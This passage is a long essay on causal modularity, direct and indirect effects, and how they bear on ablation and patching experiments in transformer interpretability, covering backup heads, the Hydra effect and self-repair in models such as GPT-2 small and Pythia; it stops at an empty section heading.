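Cartwright's objections to the proof depend on a similar distinction between testing for causes and using them. In her 2006 paper, she argues that Hausman and Woodward's premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test. It does not follow that every causal relation would pass, or that people could use every cause to control its effect. For example, the undefusable bomb's fuse causes the explosion, but nobody can use the fuse to prevent the explosion.

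She also holds that the kind of testing they want does not need the Markov condition. If u₂ and u₃ in the storm example were spontaneously correlated, the condition would fail. But pushing the needle while u₃ stays fixed would still have no effect on the storm, so the test would give the right result.

Her best-known counterexample is a factory whose chemical process works on only 80% of the days it runs. It produces both the chemical and a pollutant when it works, and neither when it fails. The Markov condition requires the chemical and the pollutant to be independent given that the process is running, so they should occur together on 64% of the days it runs, but they do so on 80%. A filter that removes the pollutant would leave the output of the chemical unchanged, so the system has replaceable laws but violates the Markov condition.

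A defender of modularity can say that a hidden factor determines each day whether the process works, and that the correlation disappears conditional on that factor. Cartwright's example assumes that there is no such factor and that the cause is irreducibly probabilistic.

In their 2004 restatement, Hausman and Woodward also questioned Cartwright's claim that the condition typically fails for causes of this kind, but set aside most of their other disagreements with her. Cartwright and Steel have the stronger logical argument, since modularity alone does not exclude spontaneous correlations. How often such correlations occur is an empirical question. The most familiar candidates come from quantum mechanics, and in the factory example a hidden factor is a more plausible explanation than a spontaneous correlation.

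### Modular for which changes?

In *Causation*, Cartwright accepts that it makes sense to ask how much an effect would change under an intervention on its cause, and that this question has a definite answer in modular systems. But she objects to making it part of the meaning of every causal claim. The universal version does seem to fail, unless "possible" means only that someone could calculate the result.

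Whether a system is modular depends on which variables the model includes and what kind of change one considers, so a single scale from less to more modular would be misleading. Cartwright's carburetor, for example, passes the test for modularity when someone drives the airflow with a fan but fails it when someone reshapes the venturi.

Economists already have a relative notion of this sort, which Robert Engle and David Hendry call superexogeneity. A relation is superexogenous with respect to a policy if, among other things, it would remain true under that policy. Cartwright and Efstathiou, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, think this serves policymakers better than Woodward's modularity, which supports predictions only for "miracle-like" interventions that change one cause and nothing else. Real policies seldom work like that. Robert Lucas argued that people who expect a policy may change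 their behavior in ways that undermine the regularities the government based its forecast on.

Researchers who work on transformers can come much closer to performing miracles, in the sense of directly replacing a causal law. The input tokens determine the output of every head in GPT-2 small, so the heads have no separate causes, and in that respect the model is no more epistemically convenient than the toaster. But researchers can replace the law for a head's output by ablating the head. Since this produces the altered system, Cartwright's doubt about whether such a system exists does not arise.

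The carburetor's problem returns when researchers change weights instead of activations. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score candidate tokens at the end. Editing an entry in that matrix changes two equations, as widening the venturi does, whereas overwriting the embedding at one position changes only the first equation.

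## Same computation, different contribution: two senses of keeping a causal role

In GPT-2 small, the backup heads add little to the correct name's score when the model is intact, but much more when the name movers are removed, even though the backup heads' weights don't change. Whether they have kept their causal role depends on whether "role" means the computation they perform or their contribution to the output.

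A component's causal role can mean its computation, the function it applies to its inputs. For an attention head, the normalization and the matrices Q, K, V and O define that function. The role can also mean the component's contribution, the difference it makes to the output in a given state of the network. Researchers measure this by comparing the output when the component runs with the output when it is ablated, treating everything else the same way in both runs.

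In neural networks and other systems, a component's contribution can vary while its computation stays the same. Pressing the igniter on the gas grill raises the flame by 3 when the gas level is 3 and by 0 when the gas is off, but the equation Flame = Gas level × Igniter is the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests defining the effect of a change in X only relative to background circumstances, because in nonlinear systems the same change in X can affect Y differently depending on the values of Y's other causes.

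### A network with three variables

The following toy network repairs itself completely:

A = x

B = max(0, 1 − A)

Y = A + B

A copies the input, B works like a neuron that fires only when A is below 1, and Y adds up what the two have written, as the residual stream does. When x is 1, the four possible combinations of ablations give these values:

| Run | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
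| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A leaves Y at 1 because B rises from 0 to 1. Ablating B alone changes nothing, and ablating both brings Y down to 0. B's contribution is therefore 0 when A is intact and 1 when A is ablated. But B follows the same equation in the first two rows, giving 0 when its input is 1 and 1 when its input is 0. In the last two rows the experimenter overrides that equation.

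The network is also modular. Replacing A's equation with A = 0 leaves the other two true, and anyone who knows all three equations can predict the whole table. The repair can be partial. When x is 3, B makes up only some of the loss, and ablating A lowers Y from 3 to 1.

B's contribution varies because its output depends on A, even though one unit of B always adds one unit to Y. This doesn't require the kink in B's equation. With B = 1 − A, every equation would be linear and all four rows would stay the same. In a transformer, the same change in a head's output can also have different effects on the logits, because later layers and the final normalization process that output further.

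The table also bears on a question about ablation that Rushing and Nanda raise in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). If the network fully repairs the loss of a component that writes strongly to the output, is the component irrelevant, or important but compensated for? They think its "true effect" becomes unclear. In the toy network, A's contribution is 0 if B is free to respond and 1 if B is held at 0. Both figures are correct, and no further fact about A would make one of them the true effect.

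In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this dependence on the network's state to find backup components. They measure each component's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of other components, then rank components by how much the effect grows. In the toy network, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 when A is removed.

They also prove that measurements on single components of the intact model can fail to reveal a backup. Suppose we add a component N that always outputs 0, so that Y = A + B + N. On the input x = 1, B and N both output 0, Y is equally sensitive to both, and ablating either one changes nothing. No score based on these facts alone can distinguish them, though only B matters once A is removed. The same thing happens on a larger scale in GPT-2 small, where Gong and colleagues found that ablating three name movers together changed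 a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. So a component's contribution in the intact network does not determine its computation, though we can tell B and N apart by reading their equations.

Single and joint ablations can also disagree in the opposite way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses two components where ablating both leaves the output unchanged, but ablating either one alone changes it. This could happen if they push the output in opposite directions. Suppose that C always adds 1 to the output and D always subtracts 1. Removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. Yet each component contributes the same amount whether or not the other is there. A and B differ from C and D in that ablating A and B together has an effect of 1, while their separate effects add up to 0.

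### The missing arrow

Suppose a researcher studies the toy network only on inputs of 1 or more. B is always 0 there, and ablating it makes no difference. To test the arrow from A to B, the researcher feeds B the value that A had on some other input from the same range, and B stays at 0. A circuit diagram is supposed to be short, so the researcher deletes the arrow. (Feeding B a zero would have saved it, since at x = 1 this raises B to 1 and Y to 2.) The reduced model is

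A = x

B = 0

Y = A + B

The model gives the right value for every variable on every input the researcher tried. If we set A to 0, the model predicts that B and Y will both be 0, but both are 1. Anyone who trusts the diagram must conclude that intervening on A also replaced B's equation, B = 0, with B = 1, which is by definition a failure of modularity. The failure comes from an error in the diagram, as it did in the graph with an arrow from smoke to fire, and restoring the missing arrow from A to B removes it.

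If the researcher leaves B out, the model reduces to A = x and Y = A. Setting A to 0 still gives the wrong answer for Y, but the equation that fails now has A on its right-hand side, so the model violates level invariance rather than modularity. Which condition the reduced model violates depends only on whether it includes B as a variable.

Woodward treats modularity as a property of representations. He discusses a diagram of the genes that control early development in the sea urchin, which biologists built by disrupting genes one at a time. If development turned out to be more robust than the individual links in the diagram, he says, the diagram might be missing relations that keep development on course when those links fail. Similarly, if a neural network responds unexpectedly to an ablation, that is a reason to look for an arrow missing from the diagram of the network before concluding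 that its parts have no stable roles.

### Interaction and real changes of mechanism

Woodward thinks people often misunderstand modularity, and he corrects two errors that matter here. One is expecting the downstream parts of a mechanism to keep producing the same outputs after a disruption upstream. His example is a contraption in which turning the handle of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book. Along the way, a falling golf ball pulls a string that releases a toy bus, which rolls down a ramp and hits a rubber ball. If someone cuts the string, the bus stays put and the page doesn't turn. Modularity requires only that if someone then pushes the bus down the ramp by hand, it still hits the ball and the rest of the machine works as before.

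Modularity also allows causes to interact. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, so the effect of striking it depends on the conditions. Soaking matches in water changes how they light, but the relation between a burning match and the fire it starts can stay the same.

Woodward also discusses organisms in which a backup gene takes over when another gene is knocked out. Biologists can find the backup by knocking out the first gene, varying the second and checking whether the trait changes. He counts such systems as modular because knocking out the first gene does not change how the second affects the trait. B is this kind of backup for A. How much Y depends on A is unstable, since it varies with what B is allowed to do, but the equations behind that dependence do not change.

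His example of a genuine breach of modularity is a hypothetical gene network from the biologist Ralph Greenspan. Knocking out one gene reorganizes the whole network, so links between other genes disappear and new ones form. The closest equivalent in machine learning is retraining a network after an ablation.

Suppose we hold A at 0 in the toy network and train only the constant in B's equation on x = 3, where the right answer is 3. The constant will rise until B = max(0, 3 − A), which brings Y back to 3. Given an input of 0, B now produces 3 instead of 1. No arrow missing from the diagram can explain this, because B's output has changed while its inputs have not. The change also outlasts the ablation. If we let A run again and set x = 1, the retrained network returns 3, while the original returned 1. An ordinary ablation does not change the weights, so letting A run again restores the original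 results exactly.

We could write a larger model in which the constant is a variable that training acts on, and that model might be modular. But it would describe learning rather than a single forward pass.

Editing weights without retraining falls between these cases. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes patching, which alters one realized computation, from weight edits, which alter the parameters that generate every computation. An edit confined to one head still changes only one mechanism, and the other components respond only because their inputs change. For example, disabling a head changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, even though the MLP's weights are unchanged.

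Neuroscientists face both kinds of response at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes experiments on a brain region that zebra finches use for singing. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts the song immediately, while birds with permanent damage to it sing badly for a time and then recover. The paper compares this with ablating attention heads, whose loss later components partly make up for. The comparison is only partial, because a transformer compensates within one forward pass and with fixed weights, whereas a bird's brain has time to change its connections, so the recovered song may come from a different mechanism.

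### Whether a fixed computation is worth claiming

One might object that a component's computation stays fixed only because the weights do. Components therefore have fixed computations in any network whose weights do not change while it runs, including GPT-2 small and a copy of it with random weights, so this property cannot distinguish the networks people can understand from those they can't.

The objection is right about the full set of equations, but a guaranteed fact can still rule out explanations. Gong and colleagues write that an ablation "can change which circuit carries the behavior" and that it activates dormant backups. In a living cell, this might mean that new connections formed or that old connections carried different signals, and a biologist would need evidence to tell which. With frozen weights, only the second is possible. When a component behaves unexpectedly after an ablation,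 a researcher therefore knows that its inputs have changed and can find out which ones.

The claim also stops being trivial when someone describes a component more briefly than by listing its weights. "B outputs 0" and "B supplies whatever A lacks to reach 1" are both true descriptions of B on all inputs of 1 or more, but only the second is still true after A is ablated. Similarly, the weights of head 9.9 in GPT-2 small do not change during an ablation, but "copies the name it attends to" is a hypothesis about what those weights do, and it could fail on streams that the head never receives in the intact model. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state the operation that a component is supposed to perform, then derive which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

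It makes sense to apply the modularity condition to descriptions like these. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that a formalism for causality should take the standpoint of a limited agent, not an omniscient observer. A transformer's full equations are about as close as science gets to an omniscient observer's account, but people still want a shorter description.

Requiring contributions to stay fixed instead would be too strict, and even the gas grill would fail that test. If no component's contribution ever depended on another component, the network could not do anything that requires one part to use another's results.

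Researchers can look for regularity in how contributions change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied a neuron in layer 38 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it while the model judged whether statements were true or false. They gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in two earlier neurons. The later neuron's contribution to the correct verdict went from −2.1 to +3.9, changing from opposing the verdict to supporting it. Within the range of values that the earlier neurons naturally take, the contribution changed along a nearly straight line. The frozen weights guaranteed that the neuron's equation would stay the same, but only an experiment could show that its contribution would change this way.

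## Direct, indirect and total effects when components respond to one another

In the toy network of the previous section, ablating A leaves the output unchanged if B can respond and lowers it by 1 if B stays at its old value. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a treatment changes patients' behavior, and they call the first result the total effect and the second the direct effect.

### Four effects and an interaction

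Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first published in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Let X be the drug (0 for untreated, 1 for treated), M the amount of aspirin and Y the patient's recovery. Y(x, m) is the recovery when someone sets both causes, and M(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient takes when someone sets only X. Then

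Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

For the controlled direct effect, the researcher picks a dose of aspirin, and the patient takes that dose with and without the drug. For the natural direct effect, the patient takes the drug and as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, the patient goes without the drug and takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug.

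Suppose a drug helps a patient only when combined with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero. Its controlled direct effect, with aspirin held at a normal dose, is positive. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables fixed can block only the paths that run through them, so the direct path stays open.

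*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" in 1992. Pearl renamed it the natural direct effect. Earlier work on direct effects used linear equations, in which the controlled and natural direct effects are equal.

The versions differ in a system as small as this one:

M = X

Y = X + M + XM

When X goes from 0 to 1, Y goes from 0 to 3, so the total effect is 3. Setting X to 1 while M stays at 0 gives Y = 1, so the natural direct effect is 1. Setting M to 1 while X stays at 0 also gives Y = 1, so the natural indirect effect is 1. The remaining 1 comes from the product XM, which contributes only when both variables have changed. The controlled direct effect is 1 + m, so it is 1 or 2 depending on where the experimenter holds M. Modularity is not violated by this dependence on M or by the gap between the total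 effect and the sum of the natural effects.

Pearl proved an identity that shows where the interaction goes:

total effect (0 → 1) = natural indirect effect (0 → 1) − natural direct effect (1 → 0)

For the reverse transition, we start with X and M at 1 and lower X to 0 while M stays at 1. Y falls from 3 to 1, so the natural direct effect is −2. Subtracting this from the forward natural indirect effect gives the total effect, 1 − (−2) = 3. Raising X alone increases Y by 1 when M is 0 and by 2 when M is 1. In linear systems, the two increases are equal, and the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

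An interaction can also hide a cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder's total effect on survival is zero. If the hiker didn't duck, the boulder would kill them, so its natural direct effect is −1. Ducking when there is no boulder changes nothing, so the natural indirect effect is 0. The interaction is therefore +1. Survival depends on ducking and ducking depends on the boulder, yet survival does not depend on the boulder. Mueller thinks such chains are common in neural networks, because many routes usually connect any two components. Even if a circuit diagram has arrows from one head to a second and from the second to the output, ablating the first head may not change the output.

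### Which variable is the treatment?

Measuring a natural effect directly requires observing the same patient both treated and untreated, which is rarely possible. In a language model, activation patching makes this easy. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses activation patching to study gender bias in GPT-2, with the prompt as X and a neuron or attention head as M.

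One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. They report effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" and gave the neuron the value it has when the word is "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value.

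*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same terms differently. There, X is the output of the component under study, and M is everything the model computes after it. Suppose a researcher replaces one head's output with its output from another prompt and lets the later layers respond. Vig and colleagues and Mueller would call the result the head's indirect effect, but McGrath and colleagues would call it the total effect. Both names are correct, because the head is a mediator between prompt and output and also a cause with later mediators of its own. Treating the component as X is clearer for questions about how components respond to one another, because the direct effect then leaves out every response.

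Vig and colleagues also tested whether the effects of separate components add up. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of the neurons, measured one at a time, summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that neurons work synergistically. Part of the gap may arise because they measure effects as proportional changes in a ratio. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.6, their separate effects would be 0.6 each, or 6 in all, while their joint effect would be about 109. The logit difference is the logarithm of this ratio, so each neuron would add 0.47 to it and all ten would add 4.7, with no interaction.

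Vig and colleagues found the opposite with attention heads. On a test with ambiguous pronouns, the separate effects of the heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, and the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total. They explain that direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if changing the heads has the same effect whichever pronoun the prompt contains. The equation Y = X + M + XM fails this condition, because raising M by 1 adds 1 to Y when X is 0 and 2 when X is 1. However, GPT-2 small's total effect on this test was only 0.25, and effects this small nearly add up even if they multiply. For example, two successive increases of 10% make 21%, close to the 20% from adding them.

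### What a gap between direct and total effect means

To measure a component's total effect, researchers ablate it and let the rest of the model run. To measure its direct effect on the output, they could also overwrite every later component with its stored value from the intact run. They rarely need to, because the final residual stream is a sum. If the final normalization keeps its old scale L, then

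direct effect = u · (new output − old output) / L

where u is the row of the output matrix for one candidate token minus the row for the other. For zero ablation, this is the component's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed. Only components that write at the last token position can have a direct effect. Everything else reaches the output through attention heads that move information there.

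Under the same assumption about normalization, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the changes in what all the later components contribute to the logit difference. If ablating a head has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of −1, the later components' contributions must have risen by 2 in total. There is no interaction term because the final residual stream is the sum of the head's output and theirs.

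A gap between the direct and total effects can come from mediation or compensation, and its size doesn't show which. In ordinary mediation, later components depend on an earlier one and do worse without it, so an early head might have a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of −2. Most of any circuit works this way. In compensation, the later changes have the opposite sign to the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues had expected the total effect of ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation could also break later components, but in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model it was smaller. A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because changes in later components may have cancelled out.

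McGrath and colleagues illustrate two kinds of compensation with y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input, x = u in the intact network, and f is a later component. With u = 5:

| Kind of response | f in the intact network | y intact | f after x is set to 0 | y after x is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, f = −x | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, f = 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

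In both rows, the direct effect of setting x to 0 is −5, the indirect effect is +5 and the total effect is 0. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look at what f contributes before the ablation.

### Path patching

The direct effect covers one route to the output, but researchers often want to know about another, such as the route from one head through a second head's queries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements of components A and B that look the same when researchers patch whole components. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result. To distinguish them, researchers must change what B receives from A but not what the output receives from A.

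Path patching does this. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their study of indirect object identification, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, with a separate label for each place where the input x appears, the network is

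G = f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄

Each label marks one path. Changing x₁ changes what f₁ receives from f₀ and leaves f₀'s direct contribution alone.

Suppose f₀(x) = 2x, f₁(a) = max(0, a − 1), and the input is 1. The output is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Feeding 0 into x₁ alone removes the effect of the path through both layers and lowers the output by 2. Feeding 0 into x₂ alone removes the effect of the path through f₁ only and lowers the output by 1. Feeding 0 into both lowers the output by 2 rather than 3, the sum of the separate effects, because f₁ can't go below zero. Effects along paths can therefore interact, just as the effects of components do.

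Path patching runs the original functions and changes only which inputs they receive. This corresponds to Pearl's path-specific effect, in which some arguments of an equation keep their old values. Pearl came to think that choosing the signals that drive a mechanism is more fundamental to causation than setting the mechanism's output. Path patching and path-specific effects both depend on modularity, because the rerouted signals must pass through equations that still hold.

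The number of paths doubles with each component. GPT-2 small has 24 components if we count each attention layer and MLP as one, so it has about 17 million paths. Researchers therefore propose a small set of important paths, feed a different input to all the others and measure how much the output changes.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested an explanation of induction this way in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head helps the model complete a later "N" with "athan". In the simplest account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it. The induction head finds the position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. If so, the induction head's queries and values come straight from the tokens, and its keys come from the first-layer head.

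The claim about the queries scored 48.7%, the one about the values 64.1% and the one about the keys 53.3%, on a scale where 0% means that ignoring the induction heads would do as well and 100% means a perfect match. All three together scored only 28.2%. The score rose to 73.5% after the researchers added several kinds of path, including paths for information from the last few tokens and for a separate tendency to repeat words that often recur. The simple account described a real mechanism but left out much of what the heads respond to.

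A high score also doesn't show that a set of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behavior decided by a majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three reproduce the result exactly, so the test will not reveal that the other two are missing.

### Restoring a component and corrupting it

Heimersheim and Nanda call it denoising to restore a component in a corrupted run and noising to corrupt one in a clean run. The two tests differ in the same way as the two transitions in Pearl's identity, because denoising changes a component while the others are corrupted and noising changes it while the others are clean.

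Suppose A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and neither reads the other's output. The table shows how patching A alone affects the output Y under four rules for combining A and B.

| Rule for Y | Gain from denoising A | Loss from noising A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B + AB | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| AB (both needed) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| max(A, B) (either is enough) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

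Only noising detects the two components when the output requires both, because restoring one has no effect, and only denoising detects them when either is enough, because corrupting one has no effect. In every row, the gain from denoising A plus the loss from noising B equals the total difference between the two runs. The average in the last column is A's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors, and it is the same 0.5 whether both components are required or either is enough.

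In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) propose taking the minimum of a component's contributions instead of the average to find out which features or components are redundant. This works if a component that adds nothing to some set of others also adds nothing to any larger set. The product AB breaks that condition, because A adds nothing by itself but adds 1 once B is present. The rule max(A, B) satisfies the condition, but the minimum is 0 for both components, so the method would class both as redundant even though removing both would destroy the behavior.

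Denoising can also miss components that another component reads from. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognizes the combination. Noising identifies the word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the results of everything before it. A component that restores the behavior may therefore be only the last step in the computation.

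They suggest thinking of backup heads as an OR gate, like the last row of the table, but the comparison is only partly right. In the OR gate, both components are active in the clean run, so copying either one's clean value into a corrupted run restores the output. A backup head contributes little in the clean run, so copying its clean value restores little, and denoising can miss the head just as noising does.

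Mueller uses another of Hall's examples to distinguish overdetermination from preemption. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment, its breaking is overdetermined, since either throw would have been enough. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and says that a simple ablation would find the preempting component but not the backup. However, ablation finds the preempting component only if the backup compensates incompletely, as it usually does in language models. Billy's throw is a complete backup, so the bottle would still break if Suzy's throw were removed.

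As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect of its own.

Mueller advises researchers to test in both directions and also to force inactive components to be active. In the toy network, forcing B to 1 when the input is 1 would raise Y from 1 to 2, which shows that B can affect the output. But forcing the idle component N to 1 would also raise Y to 2, so distinguishing B from N still requires ablating A, as in the method of Gong and colleagues.

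### What freezing assumes

Measuring a direct effect by holding later components at their original values can create a combination of values that the network may never produce by itself. In the toy network, B supplies whatever A lacks to reach 1, so no input gives an output below 1. Ablating A on an input of 1 leaves A at 0 and B at 1, the same state the network would reach on an input of 0. Measuring A's direct effect requires holding B at 0 as well, which gives an output of 0 that no input produces.

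*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) similarly argues that, in medical studies, a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention. Freezing a transformer's components meets this condition, since it takes only a few lines of code. It is harder to determine what the result implies about the network's ordinary behavior.

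An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how much the replacement value can matter. GPT-2 small completed prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" with a number 88.1% of the time. When the researchers corrupted the number with random noise and passed the result through head 5.6, the rate fell to 82.5%. Doing the same with head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. When they instead gave the heads their values from a prompt with a different number, the rate stayed at about 88%. They tentatively suggest that these heads help the model recognize that the earlier token was a number at all. If so, both measurements are correct total effects of different changes in the heads' output.

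Leaving components free to respond also involves an assumption. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which argues for stating the assumptions behind causal claims, lists among those of activation patching that it does not activate dormant parallel circuits. If it does, the measured total effect is still correct, but a small effect is no longer evidence that the component did little in the intact network. Lin and Liu searched ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a larger audit of 30 papers, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, so the result is weak evidence about the papers' main text.

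Freezing is safest when the frozen components only add to the final stream, because addition works the same way however unusual the combination. It is riskier when a frozen component feeds one that can still respond. If a researcher ablates a name mover and freezes some of the later heads, the remaining heads receive a stream that lacks the name but still contains some of its usual consequences. Ordinary prompts may never produce such a stream, and short descriptions of those heads could be wrong for it.

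## What happens when a component is removed: backup heads, the Hydra effect and lost erasure

Researchers measure how strongly the rest of a transformer responds to an ablation by comparing the ablation's total effect with its direct effect. They first noticed the response in a few heads of GPT-2 small, then found it after ablating whole layers of a larger model, and later after ablating single heads on ordinary text. Its size varies widely between models, tasks and individual tokens.

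### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

When Gong and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the indirect object identification task, the logit difference fell by only 0.28, even though these heads directly raise the score of the correct name. That lowers the odds in favor of the correct name from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

The eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss when the name movers are removed. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the heads their own method had identified as backups. The logit difference dropped sharply, so those heads had been maintaining the behavior after the name movers were removed.

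Backup heads can be active even when no component has been removed. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that backup name movers move names in the intact model when it runs on more general text. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. These heads can evidently move names, but on IOI prompts they do little of this while the name movers are working.

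### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model in DeepMind's Chinchilla family and tested it on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball).

For each prompt, they took the token that the model ranked highest and recorded each layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's output added to that token's logit. They then replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on another prompt, let the later layers run, and recorded the direct effects again. They used 15 replacement prompts each time because the results varied a lot between replacements.

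McGrath and colleagues show examples in which ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they concede that the myth doesn't fit exactly.

In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the score of the favored token, and after the ablation they lowered it by less. This is the erasure pattern f = −x from the previous section. It supports the output as a backup would, although no component has taken over the ablated component's work.

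To measure the recovery, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared the total with the direct effect of the ablated layer for each prompt. In the middle layers, where the recovery was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Ablating a layer that had been adding 2 logits would therefore lower the output by about 0.6 logits. The average recovery was incomplete at every layer after the 13th.

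The direct effect of the ablated layer predicted the response best at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variation. Almost all of the response to ablating that layer came from MLPs erasing less. Extra contributions from attention mattered much more when an earlier layer was ablated. So the most predictable compensation in the study was lost erasure, not the increased contribution from other heads that gives the Hydra effect its name.

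The first layers did not follow the pattern. They have almost no direct effect, but ablating them does great damage because so much depends on them. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

More attention layers may respond than the few that McGrath and colleagues found, because they measured a layer's response by what it added to the score of one token. This measure would miss a layer that changed only what it passed on to later layers. They also note that the attention layer whose contribution grows may be replacing features that the ablated layer would have supplied to other layers. Ablating several layers at once could help to settle whether it does.

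### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of the text a language model processes, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on The Pile, a large text collection used to train the Pythia models. They tested three Pythia models, three sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models.

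Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the token that actually came next. They defined self-repair as the total effect on this logit minus the head's direct effect. Because most heads matter on only a few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect.

Many heads in the later layers of all seven models showed self-repair. Ablating a head in an early layer typically caused breakage, meaning that later components did worse without it. Repair was partial on average, so ablating a repaired head still slightly reduced performance.

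Repair was much less consistent on individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Heads 23.1 and 20.14 showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit, even though 20.14 often had a large direct effect. Sometimes the later components added back more than the head had supplied, and the model did better without the head.

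This is why they hesitate to give a single percentage for how much models repair. If a head's direct effect is 0.01 and later components add 0.1 when it is removed, the repair is 1,000% of the lost effect, and a few such tokens can dominate an average.

Some of the variation may come from the neurons involved. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer, many of which lower the correct token's logit in the intact model and lower it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of cases. But the helpful neurons differ between prompts, and for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their effects partly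 cancelled out.

Like McGrath and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda studied only the repair of direct effects. If a head mainly supplies information to later heads, their measure doesn't show whether another component supplies it when that head is removed. They note informally that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

### Newer and larger models

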